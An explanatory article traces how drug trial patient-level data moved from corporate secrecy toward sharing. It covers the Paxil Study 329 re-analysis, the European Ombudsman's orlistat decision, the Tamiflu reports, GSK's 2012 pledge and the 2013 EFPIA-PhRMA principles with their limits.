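# How clinical trial patient-level data moved from trade secret to shared resource

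## What is patient-level trial data, and why was it kept secret?

A clinical trial tests a drug or other treatment on people, usually by giving it to one group and giving another group a placebo (a dummy treatment) or an older drug. The sponsor is the company or other body that runs the trial and holds its data. Patient-level data, also called individual participant data (IPD), are the records of each person in the trial, such as their age, dose, test results, side effects and the date they dropped out, if they did. Doctors and patients rarely see these records. They usually see only totals and averages, in a journal article or on a public register of trials.

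Until about 2013, drug companies treated patient-level data as confidential property, and regulators mostly accepted this. In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) trace the practice to the mid-twentieth century, when regulators took on more responsibility for the safety and effectiveness of medicines. Companies gave regulators their trial data on the assurance that officials would keep trade secrets confidential. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept withholding safety and effectiveness data even after the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gave citizens a right to request government documents. Most large companies now let outside researchers apply for patient-level data, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, publishes the trial reports behind new medicines. But data from most randomised trials are still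 not shared, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting trials.

### One patient's record

Suppose that Maria, who is 52, joins a trial of a new antidepressant. The trial has 400 participants, half of them on placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know who is getting which. In the fourth week, Maria tells the trial doctor that she has had thoughts of suicide and that she skipped her tablets for three days. The doctor enters this on her case report form, the paper or electronic form on which staff record what the protocol (the trial's written plan) requires about each participant. The form has spaces for side effects and missed doses, but the rest of the conversation is recorded only in the clinic's own notes.

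Next the form goes into a database. Staff replace words with codes and choose a standard term for each adverse event, meaning any unfavourable change in health during the trial. If they code Maria's suicidal thoughts as "emotional lability" (unstable mood), the database no longer shows that she had them. Software calculates new figures from the old ones, such as the change in her depression score since the first visit. Staff add the key that shows who took the drug only after they have corrected errors and locked the file against further changes. *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2015), a report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, calls the result the "analyzable" data set rather than the analyzed one, because nobody ever uses a very large part of it. People who propose sharing patient-level data usually mean this file.

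A statistician then turns the file into summary tables, where Maria is one of the nine people out of 200 on the drug who had emotional lability, against three of the 200 on placebo. The table doesn't show how old the nine were, whether they had skipped doses, or whether the drug had helped them in other ways. It also doesn't show how the result would change under different rules, such as counting only people who took every tablet, which would leave Maria out. Zarin and Tse (2016), in *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, work through such choices for a trial that measures change in tumour size: which scanner to use, how to turn an image into a size, what to do with unreadable images, and whether to report the average change or the share of patients whose tumour changed by more than a set amount. Only someone with sufficiently detailed records can try other choices.

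The clinical study report, the long document in which the sponsor reports one trial's methods and results to regulators, restores some of this. It contains the protocol, the statistical plan and many more tables than an article, and its appendices usually list individual patients line by line. Maria reappears there as a row that reads "emotional lability, week 4", which repeats the code but not the doctor's words. EMA gave researchers reports on 17 trials of drugs that stimulate red blood cell production, with a median length of 1,825 pages. *Does access to clinical study reports from the European Medicines Agency* records that most came with a blank case report form and none with a completed one.

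The journal article comes last, and it counts Maria only as part of a percentage. If it covers only side effects that at least 5% of patients had, she is left out, since nine in 200 is 4.5%. *Benefits and harms of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines* (Jørgensen, Gøtzsche and Jefferson, 2020) compared the documents for 24 vaccine studies and found a median of 1,351 pages per study report and 11 per article. *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013) checked 1,080 outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, symptoms and side effects, from 101 industry trials. The study reports contained complete information on 86% of these outcomes, compared with 39% for articles and public registers combined and 23% for articles alone.

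Missing detail does not always lead to a wrong conclusion. In the vaccine comparison, the articles contained only 31% of the data points on harms that were in the study reports, but Jørgensen and colleagues found no significant difference between the pooled results from the two kinds of document.

Patient-level detail sometimes changes a trial's conclusion, as it did in the real case behind Maria's miscoded side effect. Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents, and a 2001 article implied that the drug was safe and effective for them. Other researchers later obtained the original case report forms for 34% of the 275 participants, reclassified some of the adverse events, and concluded in 2015 that the trial showed neither safety nor efficacy. The forms included events missing from the patient listings in the study report, and the original authors had reported most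 suicide-related events as "emotional lability", according to Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015).

Zarin and Tse draw a narrower lesson from the case than many campaigners did. Public registration of every trial, with summary results, might have exposed many of the other problems with the paroxetine trials. Only finding the miscoding required patient-level data, and it required the most detailed kind, because the coded file that the main sharing proposals of the time would have released already contained the wrong label.

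### Four legal terms

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes steps to keep secret, such as the recipe for a tablet's slow-release coating. It is less clear whether trial data qualify. Most American states define trade secrets broadly enough to include a compilation of data. A narrower definition applies to requests for FDA documents and covers formulas and processes for making a product. The Institute of Medicine concluded that detailed trial data should not generally contain these. Industry bodies have interpreted the term broadly. AdvaMed (2016), which represents American makers of medical devices, counted trial designs and case report forms among its members' trade secrets. EMA, however, routinely publishes blank case report forms for new medicines.

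Commercially confidential information is a wider European category, which EMA defines as information in a clinical report that is not public and whose disclosure may undermine the company's legitimate economic interest. For example, a report on an approved asthma drug might reveal plans to test it next in small children. EMA says in *Clinical data publication* that clinical data are generally not commercially confidential, though particular passages may be. *Lack of proportionality* (2012) noted that EU member states had no common definition of the category, and *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* (2023) noted that there was still no clear legal test for it.

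Regulatory data protection bars rivals, for a fixed period, from relying on the first company's trial data to get their own products approved. A maker of generic drugs normally shows that its tablet delivers the same ingredient to the blood in the same way, and relies on the original company's trials for everything else. While the protection lasts, the regulator does not accept applications that rely on those trials, even if the trials are fully public. Because the protection does not depend on secrecy, it considerably weakens the case for keeping the data secret. Kim (2016), in *Knowledge Sharing as a Social Dilemma in Pharmaceutical Innovation*, argues that where such rules shield the original drug from generic competition, secrecy as such does not solve the problem of rivals free-riding on one company's investment.

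Companies call work or data "precompetitive" when they do not expect to compete on it and so are willing to share it with rivals. In the Biomarkers Consortium, an American partnership of public bodies and companies, drug makers pool the records of patients who received placebo to model how a disease progresses. Those patients did not take the drug being tested, so rivals can learn little about a company's product from their records.

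### What a rival could gain

A rival could use the data to win approval for its own version of a drug in a country where regulatory data protection is weak or absent. The American trade association PhRMA and the drug company AbbVie both raised this concern with the Institute of Medicine, naming Brazil and China among the countries that worried them. The committee accepted the argument but narrowed it, because a rival gains from taking a data package only where the regulator requires one. By PhRMA's own account, India approved drugs largely because another country had already done so, and asked for confirmatory tests on as few as 16 Indian patients, so a rival there had little use for the full records. The danger was greater for biologics (medicines made from living cells), since Brazil required at least some clinical data for these and gave the original data no protection.

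Lessons in trial design are valuable everywhere. A sponsor can learn from a failed trial that a dose was too high or a measure of success too crude, and a rival who reads the file can avoid the same mistake. The drug company Schering argued in an American lawsuit that it had used what it learned from abandoned drugs to design their successors, and in 1999 an appeals court accepted this for four of the five drug files at issue. But most of this knowledge is in the sponsor's reasoning, not in the patients' records. AbbVie itself told the Institute of Medicine that a company could separate "subjective" material, such as the rationale for a study's design, from "objective" material, including patient-level data.

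For subgroups, however, a rival would want the patient-level file. Suppose that Maria's antidepressant works on average but hardly at all in people over 50. Readers of the published results wouldn't see this unless the sponsor chose to report results by age. A competitor with the file could find it in an afternoon by sorting the rows by age, then run its own trial in older patients and send its sales staff to their doctors. This is the most awkward of the commercial arguments for secrecy, because patients would also benefit from the discovery.

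Companies also worried that releasing trial data could prevent them from getting patents, because an invention cannot be patented if it is already public or obvious from what is public. The Institute of Medicine doubted that trials of approved drugs would lead to many more valuable patents, since companies generally apply for the important ones when they begin testing in people.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with rivals

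One obvious reason for secrecy was the risk of lawsuits. Patients who claim that a company failed to warn them of a risk have won very large sums, and companies paid out $1 billion or more in the litigation over the diet pills known as Fen-phen and the painkiller Vioxx. Letting more people examine trial data could lead to more claims. The Institute of Medicine found that it is unclear how many more, because many such suits concern risks that came to light only after approval, which makes the earlier trials irrelevant.

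Sponsors also feared hostile or careless re-analysis, and so did some regulators. *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?* (Eichler, Abadie et al., 2012), written by European regulators, supported more openness but rejected the idea that independent researchers have no stake in the results. Academics need publications, and a new danger in a famous drug makes a better paper than a finding of no danger. Researchers can also easily find one by chance. At the usual significance threshold, a test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, so a researcher who runs 20 independent tests on a harmless drug has a 64% chance of at least one. A false alarm could scare patients into stopping a medicine they need.

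Privacy is a better reason for secrecy than it may sound, because removing names does not make a record anonymous if someone can match the remaining details to a person. A trial of a rare disease may have 25 patients or fewer, as the industry associations PhRMA and EFPIA pointed out in *Principles for Responsible Clinical Trial Data Sharing* (2013). *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* (2012) notes that a computer file may carry more risk than the printed listings in a study report, since anyone can rearrange and combine its columns. Some older consent forms also expressly forbid sharing.

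Sharing data from an old trial is also expensive, because the sponsor may have to black out thousands of pages by hand, and the staff who understood the database have often left.

Trade secret law offers little protection against any of these. It protects information that is valuable because competitors lack it, and a damages award hurts a company without giving a competitor anything. The risk that somebody might misread results doesn't make them a trade secret. Privacy has its own laws, which protect the patient's interest, and Eichler and colleagues call patient and commercial confidentiality very different concepts. Cost may justify a fee or a delay. The European category of commercially confidential information leaves companies more room, because avoiding lawsuits is an economic interest, and the dispute is then over whether that interest is "legitimate".

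### Who might receive the data

The Institute of Medicine's *Discussion Framework for Clinical Trial Data Sharing* (2014) lists a dozen kinds of possible recipient, including teachers of statistics. Most of the dispute is over sharing with independent researchers, the public and rival companies. The list leaves out regulators, which the framework counts as possible providers of data because sponsors already submit trial data to them.

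- **The regulator** decides whether a drug may be sold. A sponsor that wants approval has to submit its study reports, and patient-level data as required.
- **An independent researcher** wants to check a result or ask a new question, and has no competing product. The sponsor can demand a contract that limits what the researcher does with the data. That matters legally as well as practically: a company that discloses information only under a promise of confidentiality can still claim it as a trade secret.
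- **The public** means anybody, for any purpose. Once data are out, the sponsor cannot take them back or choose its readers, who will include journalists, plaintiffs' lawyers and competitors.
- **A rival company** has the expertise to use the data and a commercial motive for doing so. When the industry promised in 2013 to share with researchers, it expressly left competitors out.

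## What pressure did drug companies face between 2004 and 2014?

In June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, the attorney general of New York, sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), the British company that sold the antidepressant paroxetine as Paxil, for withholding negative results. Paroxetine was the drug in Study 329, and the lawsuit came eleven years before other researchers published their re-analysis of that trial. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2012) that GSK did not make available the data from two more trials in which paroxetine failed to help depressed patients under 18.

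GSK called Spitzer's accusations unfounded. A spokeswoman said the company had already released the data in question by other means, CBS News reported. GSK settled in August, saying it wanted to avoid the cost of a defence. It paid $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of all its studies since December 2000 on a public register by the end of 2005. No other major drug maker had agreed to disclose all its studies. GSK had announced the register in the same month that Spitzer sued, so it is hard to tell how much of the plan was due to him, but the settlement made it binding.

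The register held totals and averages but no patient-level data. It still helped expose the dangers of a different drug, GSK's diabetes medicine Avandia (rosiglitazone). GSK began the register with results from 65 Avandia trials, as KFF Health News reported in *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*. Between 2005 and 2007, researchers who pooled the results of Avandia trials found growing signs that the drug harmed the heart. Doshi and colleagues judge that the release of unpublished results was critical to this finding. EMA suspended Avandia in 2010.

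### The obesity drugs and the Ombudsman

Regulators held far more detailed documents than GSK's summaries. On 29 June 2007, Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen of the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen asked EMA for the clinical study reports and protocols of 15 trials of two obesity drugs, orlistat and rimonabant. The centre is part of Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen (2011) argue in *Opening up data at the European Medicines Agency* that published articles overrate the benefits of drugs and underrate the harms, and they wanted to analyse the trials themselves. EMA refused in August and again in September, saying that disclosure would harm the companies' commercial interests. In October the researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies but cannot overrule them.

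According to the European Ombudsman's decision of November 2010, EMA refused on the grounds that competitors could use the reports to start developing the same or a similar drug and to work out the sponsor's long-term plans. It also said that the reports contained personal data and that blacking out the sensitive parts would take too much staff time, because the file for one drug alone ran to more than 500 volumes of 300 to 400 pages each. The researchers replied that the Danish regulator had already given them 56 study reports on another obesity drug, 14,309 pages in all.

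In October 2009 the Ombudsman's staff inspected the file. The seven orlistat trials the researchers wanted filled 33 volumes. The staff found nothing about how to make either drug, and no marketing or development strategies. EU courts had held that an agency may withhold a document only if disclosure would "specifically and actually" undermine a protected interest, and that a hypothetical risk is not enough. In May 2010 the Ombudsman, Nikiforos Diamandouros, concluded that EMA had not met this test and that its refusal to release the documents was maladministration.

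Diamandouros found no commercial secrets in the reports, so he did not need to decide whether patients' welfare would have outweighed them. News coverage made his finding sound broader. In July 2012, Kyiv Post's *EU agency lifts lid on drug data secrets* described it as a ruling that commercial confidentiality was incompatible with the public interest.

In January 2009 the European Ombudsman suggested a compromise in which EMA would show the reports to the researchers privately, as the European Investment Bank had once done with parts of an audit report. EMA had already told him that its rules did not let it select applicants by their motives or sign confidentiality agreements with them. He did not accept that these rules prevented private access, but EMA still refused. Without private access, EMA could only refuse everybody or release the reports to anyone who asked.

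In August 2010 EMA accepted the recommendation, citing a recent court judgment, and said it would apply the same principles in future cases. The researchers received the reports on 1 February 2011, according to The Independent's *Drug regulator accused of harming patients with secrecy*. By then rimonabant had been off the European market for two years.

EMA published a new access policy, Policy 0043, on 30 November 2010, six days after the Ombudsman closed the case. It let anyone request a company's application files once EMA had approved or rejected the drug or the company had withdrawn its application. The policy also covered old files, as BioCentury reported in *EMA releases policy on document access*.

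The Ombudsman was only one cause of the policy. EMA had been revising its access rules since at least early 2009, and it presented the result as a response to growing public demand for openness (European Medicines Agency, 2010). But in 2009 it had told the Ombudsman that the revision would open its own assessment reports, and that these could satisfy the Danish researchers in place of the companies' documents. EMA widened access further after his finding. In the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman applauds European Medicines Agency's adoption of new transparency policy*, Diamandouros said that EMA had given "wider effect" to two of his recommendations. The second concerned an Irish citizen who had asked for reports of suspected side effects of an acne drug.

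EMA released about 1.5 million pages of trial data in the 18 months to July 2012, more than a hundred times as much as in 2009 and 2010, the Kyiv Post reported. Lawyers and industry figures had underestimated the demand. They had expected little to change, according to BioCentury's *EMA's expanded transparency* (2010).

### The Tamiflu reports

Some of those pages went to Cochrane reviewers who had been trying to get them from Roche, the Swiss maker of the flu drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir). The United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu before the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and health officials in several countries said it would reduce complications such as pneumonia. Doshi and colleagues, who were updating Cochrane's review of the drug, traced most or all of these claims to a single 2003 analysis that pooled ten of Roche's own trials. The FDA had seen the same trials, concluded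 that Tamiflu had not been shown to reduce complications, and made Roche state this on the label.

The reviewers wanted the full study reports to settle the disagreement. In October 2009 Roche declined to provide them because another group was starting a similar analysis. It then offered the reviewers a contract that would have required them to keep both the data and the contract's existence secret, which they refused to sign. In December, after they had published their doubts in the medical journal *BMJ*, Roche publicly promised full study reports for the ten trials "within the coming days".

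Roche sent about 3,200 pages, without the trial protocols. When the reviewers asked for the rest, Roche questioned their independence and complained that they were copying journalists into their emails. It also asked to see their plan of analysis for the other Tamiflu trials. The reviewers thought this was reasonable and sent their review protocol in December 2010. In April 2011 Roche told them they had all the detail they needed, and that reviewing detailed information on medicines was the job of regulators.

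The regulator EMA also lacked the full study reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. In 2011 it gave the reviewers what it did have, which ran to tens of thousands of pages. The reviewers found that patients had suffered serious adverse events in trials whose published articles reported none, and they concluded that the evidence did not support the earlier claims of effectiveness.

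Roche handed over the full reports in 2013. The reviewers' 2014 update found that Tamiflu shortened adults' flu symptoms by less than a day and had no significant effect on hospital admissions.

### GSK's settlement and its promise

On 2 July 2012 GSK agreed to plead guilty to three criminal charges in the United States and to pay $3 billion, the largest health care fraud settlement in the country's history. Two charges concerned the marketing of Paxil and another antidepressant. The third was for failing to report safety data on Avandia to the FDA. According to the US Department of Justice, the missing information included data from two studies that GSK began because European regulators worried about the drug's effects on the heart. GSK also signed a five-year agreement with the US health department that required, among other things, transparency in its research practices and publication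 policies. The Justice Department did not list the sharing of patient-level data among the terms.

On 11 October GSK's chief executive, Andrew Witty, promised to let researchers request anonymised patient-level data from trials of the company's approved and abandoned drugs. A panel of outside experts would review their proposals. No other large drug company had made such a promise. Witty told reporters that he would be "a bit surprised" if GSK were still alone in two years, according to City A.M.'s *GlaxoSmithKline to reveal more drug secrets from clinical trials*.

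In its announcement, GSK gave scientific reasons for sharing its data: researchers could combine data from different studies and learn how medicines work in different groups of patients. Press reports, such as NextBillion's *GlaxoSmithKline opens door on data in bid to aid discovery of medicines* (2012), added that GSK also wanted to end suspicions that it had secrets to hide. Witty considered GSK very transparent already but admitted that not everybody believed this, according to Chemistry World's *Pharma giant tackles critics*.

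The fraud settlement may have prompted GSK's promise, but this is an inference, because GSK did not mention the settlement in its announcement. The main evidence for a link is the timing. CHEManager's *GlaxoSmithKline to Reveal More Drug Secrets* (2012) pointed out that the promise came three months after the fine. GSK also had a reputation to repair, having just pleaded guilty to withholding safety data. But a spokesman said in July 2012 that the company was already sharing patient-level data with outside researchers case by case, on condition that other experts first reviewed the researchers' plans.

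GSK also had reason to expect that EMA would soon open the data anyway. Hans-Georg Eichler, EMA's senior medical officer, said that summer that the industry had "done a disservice to itself" and that openness would help rebuild trust in both companies and regulators. Declan Butler reported in *Nature* that EMA intended to open all new trial data sets from the following year; *without trust, it’s no idea at all…* (1boringoldman, 2012) reproduces his article. GSK may well have preferred to design its own system first, though it never gave this as a reason.

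BioCentury's *GSK pledges to release detailed data to researchers* (2012) reported that GSK planned to take requests for trial data from January 2013, but its request site didn't open until May. The site listed about 200 studies at first, mostly global trials since 2007. GSK chose the review panel's members itself. According to GSK, Patrick Vallance, its head of drug research, said he wanted an independent body to take over and add other companies' trials.

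### AllTrials and the European plan

AllTrials, the best-known campaign of the period, called for sponsors to register every trial and publish the results and the clinical study report, but it did not ask for patient-level data. It began in January 2013, so it can't have caused GSK's promise of October 2012. *Bad Pharma*, a book by the British doctor and campaigner Ben Goldacre about how companies hide unfavourable trials, had come out shortly before that promise. By February 2013, AllTrials had the support of the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, two of Britain's largest research funders, and a parliamentary committee had announced an inquiry into missing trials, as The Independent reported in *GSK to publish clinical trial data for drugs*.

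GSK joined the AllTrials campaign in February 2013 and committed to publishing the clinical study reports for all its medicines after they were approved or abandoned, once the results had appeared in a journal. It also planned to publish the reports from its older trials of how drugs affect patients' health, going back to the company's formation in 2000. GSK noted that its plan for patient-level data went further than the campaign's demands. But Tom Jefferson, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, said it was not clear whether GSK would publish the reports in full, according to *GSK backs campaign for disclosure of trial data*.

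Companies could choose whether to join AllTrials, but they had to follow EMA's rules if they wanted to sell new drugs in the EU. Under Policy 0043, EMA released a document only when someone asked for it. On 24 June 2013 it issued a draft policy of publishing trial information for every drug that companies submitted, whether or not it approved the drug. EMA argued that this would make drug development more efficient and let outsiders check the agency's conclusions (Cohen 2013, *EMA consults public on plan to increase transparency of drug trial data*). *Big Pharma, Big Data* (Jack 2013) traced the plan back to the Danish request of 2007 and reported that companies feared for their business models.

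### July 2013

On 21 July 2013 the *Guardian* reported on an email that a drug company employee had leaked. Richard Bergström, head of the European trade association EFPIA, had sent it to directors and lawyers at Roche, Merck, Pfizer, GSK and many other companies, according to Pharmafile's *Secret EFPIA memo on data transparency leaked* (2013). It described a joint campaign by EFPIA and its American counterpart, PhRMA. The first step was "mobilising patient groups to express concern" about the danger to public health if people re-used trial data unscientifically. The associations would also talk to scientific societies, work with other industries that feared for their trade secrets, and build a network of academics to counter misuse of data.

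Goldacre called the plan "seedy", and GSK said it did not support the approach, according to PMLiVE's *Leaked EFPIA memo reveals transparency strategy*. Three days after the *Guardian* story, EFPIA and PhRMA announced that their members would share patient-level data with qualified researchers. Gaffney (2013) called this "an abrupt about-face" in *PhRMA, EFPIA Call for Clinical Data Transparency*.

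The leak did not prompt the industry's promise to share data, which was already planned. eyeforpharma's *The Devil is in the Detail* published the full text of the email. Bergström did not date the part that reached the public, but he referred to EMA's draft of 24 June as already published and to a conference call on 9 July as still to come, so he wrote it at least twelve days before the *Guardian* story. When he wrote it, EFPIA's board had approved a joint position paper on sharing data, PhRMA's board was due to confirm it two weeks later, and both planned to issue press releases in the week of 22 July.

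| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 June | EMA publishes its draft policy |
| Between 24 June and 9 July | Bergström writes that EFPIA's board has approved the joint position |
| 18 July | Date on the text of the industry principles |
| 21 July | The *Guardian* reports on the email |
| 24 July | EFPIA and PhRMA announce the principles |

So the leak did not cause the industry's decision to share data, determine the wording or bring the announcement forward. Fierce Biotech's *Leaked memo shows resistance to data transparency* reports that EFPIA had told the *Guardian* an announcement was due that week. The leak may have affected what companies did afterwards, for instance by making it more damaging to break the promise, but there is no direct evidence of this. Earlier pressure could still have influenced the decision, since EMA's plans, AllTrials and GSK's example all came before the email.

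The email is better evidence of what the associations wanted. Bergström put the promise and the lobbying under one heading and put the same people in charge of both. He also objected to EMA's draft, writing that its controls on re-analysis of patient-level data would be unenforceable and that publishing reports on failed applications could damage a product's commercial future. The associations were preparing to support AbbVie, which was suing EMA to stop it from releasing study reports. They were also lobbying to remove from a draft EU law the statement that such reports do not "in general" contain commercially confidential information.

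The email shows that the industry was preparing to share data voluntarily while it resisted compulsory publication. It is reasonable to infer that the voluntary scheme was meant to head off the compulsory one, though the email does not prove this. PhRMA's president, John Castellani, gave the inference some support when reporters asked whether the associations would back a law requiring companies to follow the principles. He called such a law "unnecessary", Gaffney reported.

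Bergström gave eyeforpharma a different explanation. He said that the email described how to make the commitment work, which required support from patients and scientists, and that "mobilise" was ordinary industry language. This fits the email's second step, which was partly about consulting scientific societies on the commitment. It fits the first step poorly, because in that step patient groups were to voice concern about the re-use of data. Eichler and other European regulators shared that concern, so the industry did not invent it.

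Bergström also complained that the *Guardian* had ignored the context even though EFPIA had forwarded it the whole email. The reporter, Ian Sample, replied that the message he received did not contain that material, and that EFPIA had answered his specific questions with a general statement. Some people on the email's distribution list told Sample they were uncomfortable with the strategy. The European Patients' Forum, a federation of patient groups, denied that the industry had mobilised it. Its *Clarification of The Guardian's article* (2013) says the Forum had consistently called for the publication of all trial results.

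The industry's principles took effect on 1 January 2014. They did not stop EMA, which adopted its final publication policy that October.

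## What did the industry promise in 2013, and what did it hold back?

PhRMA and EFPIA made five commitments in the *Principles for Responsible Clinical Trial Data Sharing*. Only the first covers patient-level data.

| Commitment | What companies share | With whom | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data for researchers | Patient-level data, tables of results, protocols | "Qualified" researchers with a proposal | On request, after the US and the EU approve the drug for the use in question | The company, with a review board that includes outsiders |
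| 2. Public access | Synopses of study reports filed with regulators since 1 January 2014 | Anyone | Within a "reasonable period" after approval | The company, which may black out passages |
| 3. Results for participants | A factual summary | People who took part in the trial | No set date | Companies, working with regulators |
| 4. Certification | A statement that the company has procedures for sharing | Anyone | No set date | The company |
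| 5. Publication | At least the results of phase 3 trials (the large, late ones) and others of medical importance | Journal readers | No set date; abandoned drugs included | The company submits, the journal accepts or rejects |

Suppose a university researcher wants to find out whether Maria's antidepressant works in people over 50. She sends the company a proposal with her hypothesis, her plans for analysis and publication, her team's qualifications, her funding source and any conflicts of interest. The company and its board consider whether she is qualified and whether her purpose is legitimate. The company can still refuse if someone could plausibly identify the patients, or if their consent forms or a contract with another company rules out sharing. If it agrees, she must promise not to pass the data on, use them for anything else or try to identify anyone. The company may also require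 her to work on its computer system and tell it about any safety problem she finds.

Researchers have no claim to the data until both the United States and the EU have approved the drug. The first commitment excludes failed drugs, although GSK's 2012 promise had included them. It also excludes trials that tested an approved drug for an unapproved use. Study 329 tested paroxetine in adolescents, a use the FDA never approved, so the researchers who re-analysed it could not have demanded the data under the industry's principles.

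Companies kept most of the control over these decisions. Each sets up its own board, which must include scientists or health professionals from outside the company. The company publishes their names and any ties they have to it. These outsiders take part in the review, but nothing in the text lets them overrule the company.

### No sharing with competitors

PhRMA and EFPIA attached three pages of questions and answers to the commitments, in which they said that companies were not committing to share patient-level data with competitors. The associations argued that a new drug cost $1.2 billion on average, that only two medicines in ten earned back the money spent on them, and that a rival with the data could "free ride" on this investment to get a competing medicine approved. Companies could therefore consider any "potential competitive use" when judging a request, and it would be "appropriate"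 for them to refuse a competitor.

This gives companies a broad right to refuse, though they may still share with a rival. The associations did not define competitive use precisely, and they also told companies to look for conflicts of interest between themselves and the applicant. Applicants have to name their funders, so a company could turn down a professor whose study a rival was paying for.

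The associations maintained that trial data were worth a great deal to rivals, and they offered the data to researchers on terms designed to keep rivals out. Even if hundreds of academics studied a file on those terms, it would remain a competitive asset, so the principles did not make trial data precompetitive.

Companies did pool some information with one another. Richard Bergström, EFPIA's director general, told a workshop in Brussels in August 2013 that members were already doing so in the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a €2 billion partnership between the EU and the industry (Moran 2013, *A Roadmap for Sharing Clinical Trial Data*). That sharing took place inside joint projects, whereas the principles deal with requests from outsiders.

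Bergström also said that most members were "quite relaxed" about releasing the study reports for most products. He estimated that commercial worries applied to about 10% of products, including some biologics and old drugs with a new use. If he was right, a much narrower exclusion might have been enough, at least for study reports. Neal Parker, a lawyer at AbbVie, argued that companies had to control the release of data because which data are sensitive depends on the product and its competitors. He suggested that companies might even need to withhold details of adverse events, though AbbVie might release information to someone who promised not to share it with competitors. Alastair Kent of Genetic Alliance UK, which represents rare disease groups, thought that a proportionate system should not exclude competitors at all, since drug companies also researched rare diseases.

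### The "responsible alternative"

In the press release of 24 July, Bergström called the commitments a "responsible alternative" to other proposals in the EU (EFPIA, 2013). The main one was EMA's draft publication policy. The associations had been working on the commitments since at least April, and EFPIA's board approved them on 24 June, the day EMA issued its draft, according to eyeforpharma's *Richard Bergström Explains Transatlantic Joint Principles for Clinical Data Sharing*.

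The two plans differed most in what they gave the public. EMA would put the reports on its website, while the companies would publish only synopses and consider requests for the rest. Intellectual Property Watch's *EFPIA, PhRMA Release Joint Principles For Clinical Trial Data-Sharing, To Criticism* (2013) reported that the campaign group Health Action International criticised this limit. The associations defended it on the grounds that applications to regulators often run to millions of pages. That explains why a patient might prefer a synopsis, but it is a weak reason to keep the full report from people who want to read it.

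EFPIA soon used the principles to argue against EMA's draft policy. Its *Submission of comments on 'Policy 0070'* (2013) asked EMA to consider what the policy would add to the industry's commitments, and said that giving access to patient-level data was the companies' own responsibility. It also complained that EMA would release such data without first reviewing the applicant's qualifications or plan of analysis. This was a fair point, and Eichler and other regulators, including EMA officials, had argued in 2012 that researchers should submit a full plan first. EFPIA added that most requests for EMA's documents came from drug companies, which it took as evidence that the contents were commercially valuable.

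Meanwhile, PhRMA was resisting an FDA proposal to release data with identifying details removed. It cited patient privacy and competitive secrecy, according to Pink Sheet's *Clinical Data Disclosure*.

The principles were voluntary. Bergström attributed this to American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and said that EFPIA would eventually make them binding on its own members. He described the principles as a minimum that companies such as GSK would exceed.

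### Doshi's objection

Campaigners attacked the principles at once. Ben Goldacre called them "weak and filled with loopholes", while Trish Groves, deputy editor of the *BMJ*, thought supporters of openness had won "a battle, if not the war", according to PMLive's *Pharma's data sharing principles "weak and filled with loopholes"*. In a letter to the *BMJ* on 20 August 2013, *EFPIA-PhRMA's principles for clinical trial data sharing have been misunderstood*, Peter Doshi, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, complained that people were reading the text as more generous than it was.

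Reports had said that every member company would set up an independent or external panel. Doshi pointed out that the text required only a board with some members who were not employees. It didn't specify how many or bar people with financial ties to the company, although the company had to disclose those ties.

Doshi also objected to the impression that companies were about to open vast stores of data. He read the principles as applying almost entirely to future trials, leaving out tens of thousands of completed trials of drugs already in use. The text is vaguer, setting a cut-off date for synopses but none for patient-level data. But the industry understood it as Doshi did. According to Gaffney, PhRMA's president, John Castellani, told reporters that older trials were left out because the patients might not have consented to sharing and because many approved drugs were already being studied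 after approval. The second reason is weak, since older trials had helped expose the dangers of Avandia.

Neither association seems to have answered Doshi's letter directly. At the Brussels workshop a week later, Goldacre raised the same two objections and said of older trials that the promise "gets us nothing from the past". EFPIA maintained that companies already published much of their older data. Others at the workshop said that companies often lacked the records for drugs they had bought from other firms. Eyeforpharma had asked Bergström about hand-picked panels in July, and he had replied that the industry would not have bothered with the principles if it didn't want them to work.

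Bergström also told the workshop that the details of requests would be public. Castellani had told reporters in July that a requirement to disclose rejected requests would prevent questionable behaviour. The principles contain no such requirement. Companies have to publish their review process and the names of the outside reviewers, but they can keep the requests and refusals private.

### What companies said about their own compliance

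The associations surveyed their members in 2016, and all 44 eligible companies replied. According to *EFPIA-PhRMA Principles for Responsible Clinical Trial Data Sharing* (2017), the companies had received 1,062 requests since January 2014, of which 679 were for patient-level data. They had approved 750 requests and denied 185, so they approved 80% of those they had decided. Many of the denials were for data from before 2014, as one would expect from Doshi's reading. Seven companies still had no system for receiving requests, and only 11 reported that researchers had published a new analysis of their data.

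EFPIA ran a second survey, which it called the 2021 survey, between July and September 2020. It sent an online questionnaire to companies that had been members for more than a year and sold at least one product in both the EU and the United States. All 34 companies replied, and EFPIA added the answers of one smaller vaccine company.

Of these 35 companies, 34 said they shared patient-level data from trials of approved medicines, and all 35 said they had a system for handling research proposals. Fewer had published their review process (86%), set up a review board (83%) or named the board's members (about half). Some companies that answered "no" to these questions explained that they used a platform shared with other sponsors.

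EFPIA relied on the companies' word and described no check against actual trials. The main item was a yes-or-no question about whether a company shared patient-level data, so a company that had released one file could give the same answer as one that had released hundreds. Companies also had a reason to say yes, because EFPIA requires its members to follow the principles and asked for each company's name on the form. EFPIA contacted companies whose answers suggested that they were not complying, and the published figures include policy changes that companies agreed to afterwards. The figures may therefore overstate how many companies were complying when the survey began.

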